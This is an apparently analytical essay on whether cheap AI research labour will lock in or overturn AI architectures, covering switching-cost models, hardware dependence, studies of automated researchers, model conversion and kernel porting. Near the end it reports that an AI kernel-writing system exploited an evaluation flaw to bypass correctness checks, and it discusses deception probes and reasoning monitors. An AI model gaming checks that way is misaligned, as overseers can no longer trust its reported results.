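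They offer the video recorder as a case of a market correcting itself. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of arriving, largely because its bigger cassette could record for longer. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later looked for lock-in using laboratory markets and found no case of people staying with an inferior product over time, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But a laboratory market cannot reproduce decades of investment in skills and equipment, so the result is better evidence about people's ability to coordinate than about the cost of replacing what they have built.

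A lab is much more like the owner of a technology than like one of Arthur's users. It chooses a design for thousands of its own later experiments, so it gets much of the benefit of learning to use a new one and can accept poor early results for better later ones. If a well-funded lab knowingly keeps a worse design, the most likely reason is that replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an outcome regrettable but not inefficient, provided the lab made the best choice it could with what it knew at the time. Their strongest category, "third-degree path dependence", covers only mistakes that someone could feasibly have avoided.

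That is less reassuring when the worse design is unsafe. Liebowitz and Margolis judge efficiency by the total benefit to society, whereas a lab counts mainly its own costs and revenue. If outsiders bear part of the risk, it can be in a lab's financial interest to keep a design that society would gain from replacing. Ownership and foresight correct mistakes that cost the owner money, but an unsafe design may cost the owner very little until something goes wrong.

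### When a switch pays for itself

Economists usually discuss switching costs in connection with customers. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey that the *Handbook of Industrial Organization* published the following year, define them for a product that a buyer will purchase repeatedly. The product has switching costs if the buyer would find it costly to change from one seller to another. A lab replacing its own design may not be changing sellers at all, but its past purchases and past work favour one option in the same way. The rule for a lab is to switch when

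yearly gain × useful life > labour + compute + testing + lost tools + delay.

The yearly gain is what the new design would earn or save each year compared with the old one. The new design's useful life ends when the old design would have caught up, had the lab kept improving it, or when something better makes both obsolete. Compute covers retraining and the experiments needed to make the new design work. Lost tools are those the lab built for the old design that do not work with the new one. Delay is the revenue and progress the lab gives up during the change. The condition in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* also discounts later gains, which makes little difference over a year or two.

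In this invented example, all amounts are in millions of dollars. Switching to a new design costs the lab 100, made up of 40 for labour, 35 for compute, 15 for testing and 10 for delay. The lab loses no tools by switching. The new design gains it 60 a year for a year and a half. The table shows how automation changes the decision.

| Case | Cost | Total gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 60 × 1.5 = 90 | Keep the old design |
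| Labour ten times cheaper | 64 | 60 × 1.5 = 90 | Switch |
| Labour ten times cheaper, gain lasts half as long | 64 | 60 × 0.75 = 45 | Keep the old design |

Cutting the labour bill from 40 to 4 reverses the first decision. In the last case, AI also improves the old design so quickly that the new one loses its advantage after nine months, and the lab keeps the old design.

In each case, the lab switches only if the new design stays ahead long enough to repay its cost. That takes 20 months at the starting values and about 13 with cheap labour. The gain originally lasts 18 months, so cheap labour alone would make switching worthwhile, but if AI also shortens the gain to less than 13 months, the lab keeps the old design. Even free labour would leave a cost of 60, which takes a year to repay. Automation therefore raises design turnover only if it cuts the cost of switching by a larger proportion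 than it cuts the new design's useful life.

Halving the useful life assumes that AI improves the old design much faster than the new one. This assumption might be wrong, because a young design usually has more easy improvements left. If automated researchers worked equally well on both, the new design could stay ahead for the full 18 months or extend its lead. But if Cunningham and colleagues are right that AI will at first help most with refinements, the old design will benefit more.

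The other costs will change too. AI can write and run tests, and better extrapolation from small training runs would save compute. AI can also shorten the changeover, although a lab loses more ground with each month of delay when its rivals are improving faster. Porting tests, covered in a later section, mostly measure the labour cost, which automation was likely to reduce first.

### Chips and safety tools

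Some of the largest costs come from investments that work with only one kind of design. The most important of these are investments in hardware and software, which Sara Hooker, then at Google, described in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better in principle. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the basic method for training them by the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to it. The method took off only decades later, when researchers began running it on graphics chips made for video games.

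Today's AI chips are built for large matrix multiplications, so the lottery favours designs that consist mostly of them, such as the Transformer. A design that needs other operations may use these chips inefficiently. If this raised the compute cost in the example from 35 to 70, the switch would cost 99 even with cheap labour, and the lab would not switch.

Automation should make the software side of the hardware lottery matter less. Writing fast chip code for an unusual operation used to require rare specialists, and many ideas were never properly tested because nobody with those skills worked on them. The hardware side will change more slowly. Hooker wrote that developing a new generation of chips typically took two to three years and tens of millions of dollars. AI may shorten the design work, but a lab still has to pay for new chips and wait for a factory to make them.

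Arthur's feedback also operates between companies. Chipmakers design for the architecture that labs use, and labs choose architectures that run well on the chips they can buy. A lab that uses someone else's chips cannot easily break this cycle. Google designs both chips and models, so it is closer to the owner that Liebowitz and Margolis describe, and could develop a new architecture and a chip for it together.

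Switching architectures can also destroy a lab's investment in safety tools, such as monitors that read a model's written reasoning and probes trained to detect signs of deception in its internal activity. Probes are small programs fitted to one network, so a lab has to retrain them even for an ordinary new model. A different architecture may store information so differently that probes won't work even after retraining.

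Suppose equivalent tools for the new design would cost 30. Switching with cheap labour then costs 94 instead of 64, which is more than the gain of 90, so the lab keeps the old design. AI labour could reduce this cost by rewriting the monitors, but the lab would also need evidence that the new monitors work. Part of that evidence comes from watching a model in use for months, and extra programmers cannot speed that up much.

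This cost discourages the lab from replacing a design that people can monitor, but it also discourages replacing a flawed one if the lab has spent years building tools around the flaw. It affects the decision only if the lab must have the tools. A lab willing to release a model without working monitors will not spend the 30, so its switch still costs 64. Customers or regulators could change this by requiring equally good monitoring of any new design before release, which would give the lab a financial reason to prefer designs that are easy to monitor.

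### Whether a leader wants a new design

The switching rule determines whether a change would be profitable, but a leader and a newcomer can value the same design differently. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would. Suppose a leading firm earns 100 a year, and a new design would earn 130 a year for whoever controlled it and make the old one worthless. A newcomer would gain 130, but the leader would gain only 30 because it would lose the 100 it already earns. This "replacement effect" assumes that nobody else will introduce the design if the leader does not.

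Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model, a newcomer will get the invention if the leader doesn't. Suppose the new design is better than the old one but does not make it worthless. The leader earns 130 if it gets the invention. If the newcomer gets it, the two firms compete, and the newcomer earns 50 while the leader's profit falls to 40. Getting the invention is therefore worth 90 to the leader but only 50 to the newcomer, so the leader is willing to spend more. The leader has more at stake because competition lowers the firms' combined profit. It may even patent an invention and leave it unused.

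Gilbert and Newbery assume that the firm willing to spend more is certain to win. In Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983), spending more only makes an early discovery more likely. The leader keeps earning its old profit during the search, so it is in less of a hurry than the newcomer. If the invention is radical enough, the leader spends less than the newcomer and is therefore less likely to make the discovery.

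Cheap automated research undermines Arrow's assumption because it makes others more likely to find the new design. The leading labs are already close competitors, and none can safely assume that a design it ignores will stay undiscovered. The replacement effect may also be weak while labs depend more on investors than on profits from their current models. It would strengthen if one lab earned large, secure profits from an established design.

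Gilbert and Newbery's result should hold best where more computing power reliably brings earlier results, as may be the case when refining an existing design. Reinganum's model seems to fit the search for a new architecture better, since thousands of automated researchers might still be looking in the wrong place. If so, leaders would tend to win the races for refinements, while newcomers would have a better chance in the rarer races for new architectures.

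Pre-emption also requires a way to keep the rival out after winning. A patent can do that, but secrecy does not stop a rival from discovering the same design independently. Leaving a new architecture unused becomes riskier as research gets cheaper, because a rival will probably find it sooner. A leader would then have more reason to use the new design itself, even if doing so hurts its existing products.

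A firm may still hesitate to adopt a new technology if switching makes it temporarily weaker. *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology* (Pérez and Ponce, 2013) models a firm that must sell a new technology to learn how to use it well. Adoption disrupts the firm's business at first, and a rival can capture the customers the firm needs in order to learn. The firm may therefore refuse a technology that would leave everyone better off, or choose one that pays off sooner over one that is worth more in total. In the model, more competition leads the firm to adopt more technologies.

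A lab that switches to a new design could lose users to a rival if its first model with that design is worse than its last with the old one. It would also lose the revenue and feedback those users provide. Automated researchers would reduce this risk by letting the lab improve the new model privately before release. They would help less if the lab needed real customers to find the model's faults.

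### Leaders that pull away and leaders that fall behind

A race between AI labs continues after any one invention. Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled this kind of contest between two firms in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (1993). Each firm's profit depends on the size of the gap between them, which changes through chance and through each firm's efforts to shift it in its own favour. The main force in the model pushes the gap towards the position where the firms' combined profit is highest.

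Suppose the firms earn 50 each when they are level, and when one is far ahead, the leader earns 130 and the follower 10. The leader gains 80 by pulling away, while the follower gains 40 by catching up, so the leader tries harder and the gap tends to grow. If a dominant leader earned only 80, it would gain 30 by pulling away, less than the follower's 40, so the gap would tend to close. Budd, Harris and Vickers also identify weaker effects that can work in the other direction, some of which depend on the cost of effort.

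For AI, the result depends on how customers behave. If they readily move to the best model, and labs with equally good models compete their prices down to cost, the labs' combined profit is highest when one is far ahead. If many customers want a second supplier or have specialised needs, the labs may earn more together when they are close. Whatever customers do, using better AI to improve research strengthens the leader's tendency to pull away, while the spread of its advances to rivals weakens it.

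*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon, 1993) models why technological leadership has passed from one country to another. Ordinary progress favours the leading country, which has the most experience and therefore the highest productivity and wages. Occasionally a new technology appears that has more potential but is at first no better than the old one is for experienced users. The leader has no immediate reason to switch. A follower with lower wages and less experience does have a reason, and it overtakes the leader as it learns to use the new technology.

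Suppose a leading lab gets 10 units of value from each chip with the old design, and a less experienced follower gets 6. A new design would give either lab 7 at first and 15 after a year of practice. The follower gains by switching immediately, but the leader would give up 3 units per chip for a year. If the leader looks only at present returns, it keeps the old design, and a year later the follower is ahead by 15 to 10.

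The leader in the example would do better to accept the loss, because it would make the money back within eight months of the new design reaching 15. In the model of Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, the benefits of learning spread through a whole country, so no single producer has enough reason to pay for that learning. A lab keeps more of the benefit of its own learning and can plan ahead. Leapfrogging should therefore be less common between well-run labs than between countries, unless the leader misjudges the new design or its investors will not tolerate a bad year.

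Automated researchers give the leader a further defence, because it can put them to work on a second design without taking anyone off the first. A lab short of human experts had to choose between the two. The leader still has to find the chips, and it gives up more output than the follower would for each chip it moves to the new design. The strength of this defence depends heavily on how much of the leader's experience carries over. If its automated researchers can master the new design in a month instead of a year, the leader can wait for the follower to prove that the design works and then quickly catch up. If they have learned mainly from work on the old design and are poor at the new one, the follower could stay ahead for much longer.

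The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 gave DeepSeek an opening of this kind, but DeepSeek did not take the lead. There has been no comparable test for a new architecture.

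## What experiments show about AI researchers: new designs or refinements of old ones

Cheap research labour will lead a lab to replace its designs more often only if the lab uses some of that labour to explore alternatives. Automated researchers might instead spend nearly all their time refining the lab's existing designs. Since 2025, several groups have given AI systems research problems and recorded what the systems tried, which provides some direct evidence.

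A lab could change its architecture without inventing anything by replacing the Transformer with an alternative from the published literature. How often designs are replaced therefore depends on whether automated researchers look beyond the method they start with, and whether they drop it when something else works better.

### Faster versions of existing designs

The largest reported gain comes from a test that Anthropic runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

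Anthropic warns against reading 52x as a real-world training speed-up, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Comparing models is more informative and shows very fast progress at this kind of work. But the task is pure refinement, because Anthropic fixes the goal and the checks in advance. Claude gets credit for reaching the same result faster, but none for suggesting a better model to train.

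Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does similar work on software that Google uses. It keeps a population of programs, has language models alter the better ones, and scores each new version with a test that the user normally supplies (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that one scheduling rule it found recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also improved a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini, Google's main model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system also produced a circuit design that went into Google's next AI chips, and found rules for managing cached data in two days instead of months.

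The company reported these successes itself and did not say how many attempts failed. Nearly all of them improve something Google already had, which makes the existing system harder to beat. But a lab could use the computing time saved to test an alternative.

AlphaEvolve also needs considerable human help. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. A lab that changed its design might have to repeat some of that work.

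In one case, AlphaEvolve changed the structure of a design. Google researchers gave it a simple probe for monitoring a model's internal activity, and the two programs they selected from its output were both versions of a probe design called MultiMax. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the researchers call methods like AlphaEvolve promising for safety problems that amount to optimising one number or a few. Automated probe design could make these tools easier to replace when a model's architecture changes.

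### What agents change when they have a choice

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined every edit in 121 runs of four systems that work like AlphaEvolve. The runs used five language models and covered 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. An AI judge sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels agreed well with those of human reviewers.

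The agents most often tuned a numerical setting, which was not among the edits most likely to raise the score. Changing a program's structure was more likely to raise it than most other edits. About 30% of the lines the agents added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

A structural change in these tasks might mean replacing a 14-sided figure with two seven-sided ones, a much smaller change than replacing the Transformer. Structural changes might also have succeeded more often because of when agents attempted them. Still, the result suggests that agents favor refinement partly because of how they search, which a lab could change without waiting for better models.

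Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim about new neural architectures, in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. Their system, ASI-Arch, ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU hours and produced 106 architectures that they describe as state of the art. All of these use linear attention, an existing family of substitutes for the Transformer's central operation that need less compute. The search started from a human design in that family and tested new versions in models far smaller than frontier models. Outperforming other designs at that size doesn't show that any of the 106 could replace the Transformer.

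ASI-Arch still bears on lock-in because it refined an alternative to the dominant design. In Arthur's model, the less popular technology never gets the improvements that the popular one does. Automated researchers could supply them, provided a lab tells them to start from the less popular technology.

The best evidence on training methods comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and saw each other's scores. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a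 method counted only if the trained model kept its general abilities.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

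The agents' methods were very similar. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the similarity to the dominant literature on each problem. But on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into harmful answers, the agents first trained the model to imitate good answers, then switched to preference optimisation, another known method, when they saw that it scored better.

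### Choosing experiments with and without a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose good experiments. The tested model described each experiment and a second AI system carried it out, which separated the skill of choosing experiments from programming. The eight tasks covered work such as selecting training data and pretraining language models. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a common AI chip. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

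The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with less than half the compute, an efficiency 2.3 times theirs (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, ignoring compute, has doubled only about every 15 months.

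Choosing better experiments lowers the compute cost of switching designs, which cheap programming does not affect. In the previous section's invented example, switching cost 64 with cheap labour, including 35 for compute. If all that compute went into experiments and AI made them 2.3 times as efficient, switching would cost about 44. The lab would then switch even if the new design stayed ahead for only nine months, because the gain in that case is 45, just above the cost. In practice, part of the 35 pays for retraining, which better experiments would not reduce. Choosing better experiments would also help the lab improve its old design.

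Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check the literature and sort 540 of the submitted solutions by originality. "Tuned" solutions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published parts, "modified" ones changed the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contained a part with no precedent. None of the 540 solutions was "invented", nor was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

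None of the human solutions was invented either: 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The results therefore don't establish that AI can only refine old designs. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for invention to help. The more efficient AI runs tended to contain more composed and modified solutions, and modified ones were very rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. This suggests that the newest systems are becoming somewhat more original, at least where originality helps the score.

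Every TasteVal task comes with a reliable score, which most research lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike what it was trained on. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

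They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But the agents failed at deciding what to do next. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours because of small, weak tests. The agent working on tabular data rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then spent the rest of the week defending a negative result, although its AI reviewer kept recommending rejection.

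Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent and could have started over with fresh copies of themselves at any time, so labour costs cannot explain this behaviour. This is a serious problem for predictions about design turnover. Cheap labour makes it affordable to abandon a failing approach, but someone still has to recognise that it is failing and propose something else.

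The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared, but they have not yet tested models released since.

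In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 reached 0.84 times the efficiency of the best human experts, so the same model can look close to expert level on one test and fail badly on another. The standards differ, since a conference paper needs an original contribution and a TasteVal solution needs only a good score. Knowing the scoring method also seems to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

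### Why scores favour refinement

A small change to an existing design will often raise its score immediately, while a new design usually starts out worse because nobody has tuned it. Suppose the old design scores 80 and gains 0.1 with each experiment, and a new one scores 70 and gains 0.5. The new design catches up after 25 experiments, and after 50 it leads by 95 to 85. A search that keeps only the best version so far would discard the new design after its first test.

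The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made a similar mistake, though they had no formal score. They started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them quickly and settled for weaker ones.

A lab can avoid this by giving each design the same number of experiments before comparing them. In the example, it would have to commit chips to 25 runs of the new design before it saw any advantage. This is more practical when tests are fast and use little compute, which is also why refinement is so productive.

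Some qualities of a design are hard to score. Speed takes seconds to measure, but a lab may need months to learn whether people can reliably monitor a new architecture. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on such questions could contain systematic errors that both humans and AI agents miss. If automated researchers work mainly on what they can measure, a lab could keep replacing parts of its design to make it faster but rarely look for a design that is easier to monitor.

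Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and include little on generating research ideas or deciding which to pursue. Rapid progress on these benchmarks is therefore better evidence that AI will make it cheap to refine existing designs than that it will find new ones.

### From small tests to frontier models

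Almost all of these experiments used small models, because repeated tests on large ones would cost too much. A method that wins at small scale may fail at large scale. A small model trained on little data benefits from anything that helps it learn quickly, while a large model may have enough data to learn the same thing without that help. Large training runs also spread the work over thousands of chips, where communication delays and instability can cancel a gain that appeared on one chip.

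Anthropic ran into this problem in a project that tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the performance gap between a model trained with weak supervision and one trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of compute. But Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

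Chen and colleagues had more success, as their agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had practised on. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The trial took about 60 hours. It covered only ten kinds of failure, and the agent could not propose new training methods, but the result suggests that redoing part of a model's safety training after a redesign could become fairly cheap.

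Researchers have not yet settled how much small tests reveal about the frontier in general, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on the intelligence explosion.

A small test may favour a design that later fails, or reject one whose advantages appear only at large scale. Both errors favour the existing design, which has already worked in a frontier model. Suppose a lab's agents test 1,000 new designs on small models and 20 look promising, but the lab can test only two at full size. Doubling the number of agents might produce 40 promising designs, but the lab could still test only two of them at full size.

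More accurate forecasts could relieve this shortage by showing which designs are worth testing at large scale. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same series. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest possible error. This skill may be less useful for an unfamiliar architecture, which has few earlier results to learn from.

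### How familiar methods could become permanent

Coding models tend to choose popular tools even when a task doesn't call for them. Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Love Python*, gave eight models programming tasks that did not specify a language. The models used Python for 90% to 97% of standard benchmark problems. When starting new projects for which Python was unsuitable, they still used it 58% of the time. In 83% of the project tasks, they contradicted their own recommendation about which language to use, so they could evidently identify other options but returned to the default when they wrote the code.

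AI models' research ideas also lack variety. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were distinct. Yet expert reviewers rated the AI ideas they saw as more novel than human researchers' ideas. A single AI idea can therefore look original even though thousands of requests yield few distinct ideas. *rTaste* (2026) also cites Tang and Yang's (2026) finding that agents' ideas tend to stay close to the literature they start from.

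These habits could entrench an established design even if labour were free. A model's training data contains many examples of the Transformer and few of its rivals, so the model's code for a Transformer is more likely to work the first time. If that code worked in 90% of attempts and code for an alternative in 45%, the alternative would need twice as many attempts for each useful result, and every failed run would use up chip time. Attempts with the Transformer would then produce more successes, and later models would be trained on the published ones.

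Reading the literature also improves results, so agents have a good reason to follow it. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from their system, the improvement on sycophancy dropped from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible gain, though they ran each version only once. Agents get less of this help with unpopular methods because less has been written about them.

If rival labs' agents all favour the same published methods, the labs will refine similar designs and can copy each other more easily, which shortens the leader's calendar lead. A lab could instead train its agents on its own unpublished work. Those agents would then be better than a rival's agents at refining the lab's design, but they might also be slower to consider other designs.

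A lab can tell its agents to try something different, but an instruction to use a particular alternative is much easier to follow than an instruction to keep an open mind. A programmer who wants Rust should usually be able to get it by asking. Asking for open-ended exploration worked less well in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The instructions set aside 48 hours for exploration before writing, unless a second agent judged that there had been enough exploration. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

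Chen and colleagues tested the more specific kind of instruction. In 30 runs, they gave the agents a human idea to start from, and in 30 others they let the agents choose their own. The two groups performed about equally well. In this experiment, giving five agents five different human ideas did not improve the results either, but a lab can spread its agents over several approaches this way without an obvious loss.

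They also tried accepting methods only if an AI judge considered them new enough. With this requirement, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Human ideas scored 36 and 41, so the agents had been about as original as the humans even without the requirement. The more novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. In a separate audit, the more novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual method, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

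A lab can thus override the agents' default preference for familiar methods, at least for training methods on small models. Nobody has run the same test on architectures, where an unfamiliar choice would cost far more to try. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, agents that explored more widely did not get better scores, so a lab that judged its agents by such scores would also have little reason to pay for exploration.

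## What porting tests and large rewrites show about the cost of switching

Porting means moving a trained model or a body of code to a different architecture, language or chip while keeping what it does. Engineers often report how long a port took and how much computing it used, so ports give the most direct evidence of the time and computing that switching requires. But a port is easier than most redesigns because engineers can check the new version's output against the old one's. A lab that wants its next model to do something new has no such reference.

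### Converting a trained model

A lab that changes its architecture would normally have to repeat pretraining. Since 2024, researchers have developed ways to avoid most of that expense for one important change, which is replacing the Transformer's attention layers with layers that need less memory.

An attention layer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into three lists of *d* numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the current query with the key of every token so far and outputs a weighted average of their values:

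output = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*).

The model therefore has to store a key and a value for every token it has read. Linear attention stores only a table *S* of *d* × *d* numbers. Each new token adds to the table, and the query reads from it:

new *S* = old *S* + *vk*ᵀ, and output = *Sq*.

If *d* is 128 and the text has 100,000 tokens, each attention unit stores 2 × 100,000 × 128, or 25.6 million, numbers. The linear version stores 128 × 128, or 16,384. But a table of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, two popular replacements for attention, therefore have adjustable controls for how fast old information fades and how strongly they record new information. Many converted models are hybrids that also keep full attention in a few layers.

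Conversion starts from a finished Transformer, called the teacher. Engineers make a copy, the student, and replace some or all of its attention layers. They can leave the rest of each layer unchanged, as in *Attention to Mamba* (2026). The usual recipe then has two stages, according to *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026).

In the first stage, each new layer learns to imitate the layer it replaces. Both receive the same input, and training reduces the mean squared difference between their outputs. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) trains each new layer independently, so they can all train in parallel. Small errors add up when the layers are combined, so in the second stage the whole student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Each token gives the student more information than in ordinary pretraining, because the teacher provides a probability for every possible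 next token and the text shows only the one that came next.

Two projects from 2024 showed that a trained transformer could be converted to another architecture. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues converted chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using about 20 billion tokens, in under five days on eight Nvidia A100 chips. A hybrid that kept a quarter of the attention layers performed about as well as the original in chat. In *Transformers to SSMs*, Bick, Li and colleagues converted Microsoft's small Phi-1.5 model using 3 billion tokens. Their method, MOHAWK, first matches how each layer mixes information between tokens, then matches the layers' outputs.

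The cost fell much further in 2025. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, using 350 to 700 million tokens each. They estimated that converting the largest cost under $2,000. In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia used far more, about 400 billion tokens, because they also wanted to find a better design. They started from a trained model, froze the layers between the attention layers, and searched for the best type and arrangement of replacements for the attention layers. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model matched or beat similar open models on accuracy and generated long texts up to 53.6 times as fast.

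*LT2* (2026) extends the recipe to a looped Transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times. The first stage used 100 million tokens and the second used 600 million. The student kept full attention in a quarter of its layers. The table compares these token counts with the roughly 150 billion to 18 trillion tokens used to pretrain the original models.

| Conversion | Original model | Tokens for conversion | Share of original pretraining |
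|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, 2024 | Phi-1.5 | 3 billion | 2% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 20 billion | 0.13% |
| Goldstein and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5, up to 72B | 0.35–0.7 billion | under 0.005% |
| Gu and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 400 billion | 2.2% |
| *LT2*, 2026 | Ouro 1.4B | 0.7 billion | 0.009% |

These budgets cover only the training run that worked, not the researchers' failed attempts. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) describes conversion as "still brittle". Engineers can copy the teacher's weights into a Gated DeltaNet layer, but the teacher has no settings for how fast the table should fade or how strongly to write to it. The student then spends much of its training recovering from a bad start. Estimating those settings from the teacher's attention statistics cut the tokens needed to reach the same quality by a factor of 4.9 to 9.2.

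People devised all of these methods, which shows that the compute needed to switch designs can fall a long way without any AI labour. Automated researchers might find better recipes, but that would be a separate saving. The search in *Jet-Nemotron* also reduces the compute needed for experiments, because a lab can test a new attention layer inside a trained model instead of pretraining a new model for each idea.

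The loss of quality is harder to measure than the token budget. Goldstein and colleagues report that their converted models stay close to the originals. But *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that conversion can weaken a model's alignment and ability to follow instructions, which both come from later training stages, because the conversion used ordinary pretraining text. The paper says all existing methods for converting models into hybrids have this problem.

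A lab that converted its model might therefore have to repeat some of its safety training, though the trial with Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that AI could do part of that work. The lab could keep using monitors that read a model's written reasoning, since the student still reasons in text, but it would have to retrain its probes, as with any new model.

Conversion trains the student to imitate the teacher, so it suits a change that makes the same abilities cheaper to run. It is much less useful for an architecture that is supposed to learn things a Transformer cannot. A follower also cannot use it to copy a leader's closed model, because it requires the teacher's weights. Anyone can get the weights of an open model, so the architecture of open models is especially easy to change.

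### Code for a different chip

A lab's chip code consists of kernels, short programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Many of them use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A lab that moves to chips from AMD, Google or Huawei has to replace its CUDA kernels.

*KernelBench*, by Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), is the standard test of whether AI can write this code. It has 250 tasks, from single operations to whole small networks. The model receives a working version in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and has to write a faster one. The test runs both on random inputs, compares the outputs and times them. The score is

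fastₚ = share of tasks with a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast as the PyTorch version.

When *p* is 1, a correct kernel does not count if it is slower than PyTorch. When the benchmark came out, the best models matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20% of cases.

By December 2025, Meta reported in *KernelEvolve* that its own system had written correct kernels for all 250 tasks and correct versions of 160 PyTorch operations on three hardware platforms, including Meta's in-house chip. Meta wrote that development time fell from weeks to hours. These are the company's own results, and a kernel can pass a correctness test and still be slow. The in-house chip is an important case because a model cannot have seen much public code for it. Meta's engineers instead gave the system a store of information about each chip.

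Without such help, unfamiliar hardware remains difficult. *AscendKernelGen* (2026) tested models on writing kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. On the more complex tasks, the starting model failed completely. After it was trained on specialised data, 95.5% of those tasks had a version that compiled within ten attempts, and 64.3% had one that gave correct results. AI therefore reduces the cost of switching most for platforms that already have the most code, unless someone prepares data for the others.

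Some claimed speed-ups have come from faulty tests. In February 2025, Sakana AI said its "AI CUDA Engineer" made common operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside users soon found that one celebrated kernel was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels bypass the correctness check.

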